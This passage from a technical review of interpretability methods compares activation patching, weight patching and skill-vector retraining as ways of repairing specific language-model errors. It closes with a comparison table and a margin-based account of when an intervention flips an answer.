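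Most of the damage remained because the copies left the rotated residual stream in place, and the MLPs still read from it. The effect also varied with depth. Restoring the four attention submodules in layers 12 to 15 recovered 25.0% of the damage, while restoring the four in layers 8 to 11 recovered 6.4%. When Vardhan and Teja changed the length of the vectors instead of their direction, restoring attention recovered only 15.2%. In another model, OPT-1.3B, restoring attention helped more with changes in length than with rotations.

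The damage was artificial and the method needs a clean run, so this isn't a repair. But it suggests caution in interpreting Sandoval's 100%, because recovering a quarter of the gap between a faulty and a correct run would correct every answer if the wrong answer's lead were small.

### Copying weights from another model

An activation that looks important may only pass on a signal that other parts of the model create. To find where a behaviour originates, *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) copied weights instead of activations. It moved the weights of individual heads or neurons from an instruction-tuned Llama model into its base version, which follows instructions less well, and measured how far this restored an internal direction associated with following an instruction, such as writing only in capital letters.

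Activation patching between the same two models pointed to heads in the middle layers, while weight patching pointed to MLP neurons in earlier layers. Disabling a few of the middle-layer heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them alone recovered little. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues infer that the neurons create the signal and the heads collect it and pass it on.

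If the heads in Llama's layer 10 play a similar role in the 9.11 error, editing their weights might do nothing, even though transplanting their activations corrects the answer. The fault would be in the components that send them the wrong information. Whether an edit of the same size worked would then depend on whether it changed those components.

Sun and colleagues also found a threshold like Sandoval's threshold of eight heads. Disabling a fairly small set of early neurons made performance collapse abruptly, although no single neuron was responsible for the behaviour. The effects of disabling later neurons were roughly additive. Abrupt collective effects can therefore occur in real models, but the jump between seven and eight heads could still come from adding up the effects of individual heads.

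Copying weights requires a donor model that already behaves correctly, though not a donor run for each prompt. Someone who has such a model could simply use it, and Sun and colleagues propose using the method to combine several specialised models instead. Copying weights between the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B wouldn't fix the 9.11 error, because both make it. Gemma-2B would be a better candidate, because its base version failed far more often in Sandoval's tests than its instruction-tuned version.

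### Repairs that damage the original skill

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) shows that two repairs of the same size in the same place can do very different amounts of damage. The researchers taught several models simple skills, such as moving the first digit of a number to the end, without changing the models' weights. Each skill was a block of 20 learned vectors placed before the input. The skills generally worked on their own, but with two blocks in one prompt, average accuracy was at most 7.6%. Applying the same two skills in separate steps gave at least 88.2%.

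The researchers then tried to repair particular combinations by retraining the 20 vectors of one skill on eight examples. This left the skill's median accuracy on its original task between 0.9% and 23.0%, depending on the model. When the training also included examples of the original task, the median was between 88.9% and 99.0%. That version used twice as many examples, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the extra data. Both versions changed the same number of vectors in the same positions.

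The repair kept the original skill but didn't generalize. With 256 examples per combination, one model reached 90.4% accuracy on the combinations in the training data. When the first skill had been left out of training, the repair raised accuracy from 5.7% to 10.4%.

Copying activations from working runs improved 19 of 30 failing combinations by at least 10 percentage points, but the researchers found no shared location or set of heads that explained the failures. In the largest model, copying at a single location met their standard in one of eight cases, and copying a band of layers met it in one of five, so the larger intervention was not clearly better.

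### The cases compared

| Failure | Size of the change | Location | Success on unseen cases | Damage | Controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.11 error in Llama-3.1-8B | One attention submodule, or eight of its heads | Layer 10 | Not shown | Not tested | No random or unrelated donor |
| Facts in GPT-J | One MLP matrix | Nearly any layer tested | Paraphrases tested | Similar facts tested | Other layers worked too |
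| Untruthful answers in Alpaca-7B | One or 16 heads | No special location | As good as editing all heads | Answers stayed informative | Random heads often did as well |
| Sign errors in five models | One direction in two MLP layers | Late layers | 4% to 93% flipped | In Llama, 95% of correct minuses broken on determinants | Random direction flipped 1 of 923 |
| Loops in Gemma 4 E4B | Three neurons | Layer 18 | Loops fell from 18 to 2 | Little found | All five random edits did worse |
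| Loops in Gemma 4 26B | Three experts | Layers 21 and 22 | Loops fell from 9 to 6 | Little found | Random edits did about as well |
| Toxic answers in Mistral-7B | 42 heads | Selected heads | Fell from 23.7% to 2.0% | Slight loss of fluency | Steering every layer gave 6.0% |
| Artificial damage in Pythia-410M | Eight attention submodules | Layers 8 to 15 | 28.4% recovered | Not applicable | Layers 12 to 15 did most of the work |
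| Instruction following in base Llama models | Sets of neurons from a tuned model | Mostly early layers | Mostly limited to the same instruction | Unclear | Random components |
| Combined skills in Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20 input vectors | One skill's block | 10.4% with a new first skill | Small if training includes the old task | 5.7% without repair |

Ordering these cases by size would not order them by success. A rough inequality describes when an intervention changes an answer:

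dose × effect per unit of dose − compensation > margin

The margin is the wrong answer's initial lead, and compensation is whatever redundant or later components restore. Size matters only because it affects the left-hand side. A larger intervention can reach more of the components that produce the fault, as the five-layer removals did in Llama and Qwen, but it can also include components that work against the correction.

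An intervention that reduces the wrong sign's lead by more can still flip fewer cases if the initial lead is larger. In Llama's integration errors, removing five layers' contributions lowered the lead by 7.09 logits on average but flipped only one of 21 cases. In Mistral-Small's determinant errors, the average reduction was 0.32 logits, yet 11 of 142 cases flipped, compared with an expected four for random layers. The cases that flipped started with leads of only about 2 to 3 logits.

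Location and direction determine the effect per unit of dose. Direction also affects the damage to right answers, which the inequality doesn't cover.

A difference in dose can also make size look more important than it is. In Qwen, subtracting the sign direction in one layer flipped at most one of 143 determinant errors, while subtracting it in two layers flipped 11 of 39. But the two-layer test went up to a higher dose and included only errors in which Qwen had written a minus, so the number of layers wasn't the only difference.

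The margin is the easiest of these quantities to measure for the 9.11 error, since it takes only one ordinary run per prompt. If Sandoval's 95% failure rate in the chat format is right, the margin there must be tiny. Transplanting one helpful head should then have corrected the answer, but according to Sandoval's table it never did. Measuring the margin would show whether the error was unusually easy to correct or the 95% figure is wrong.
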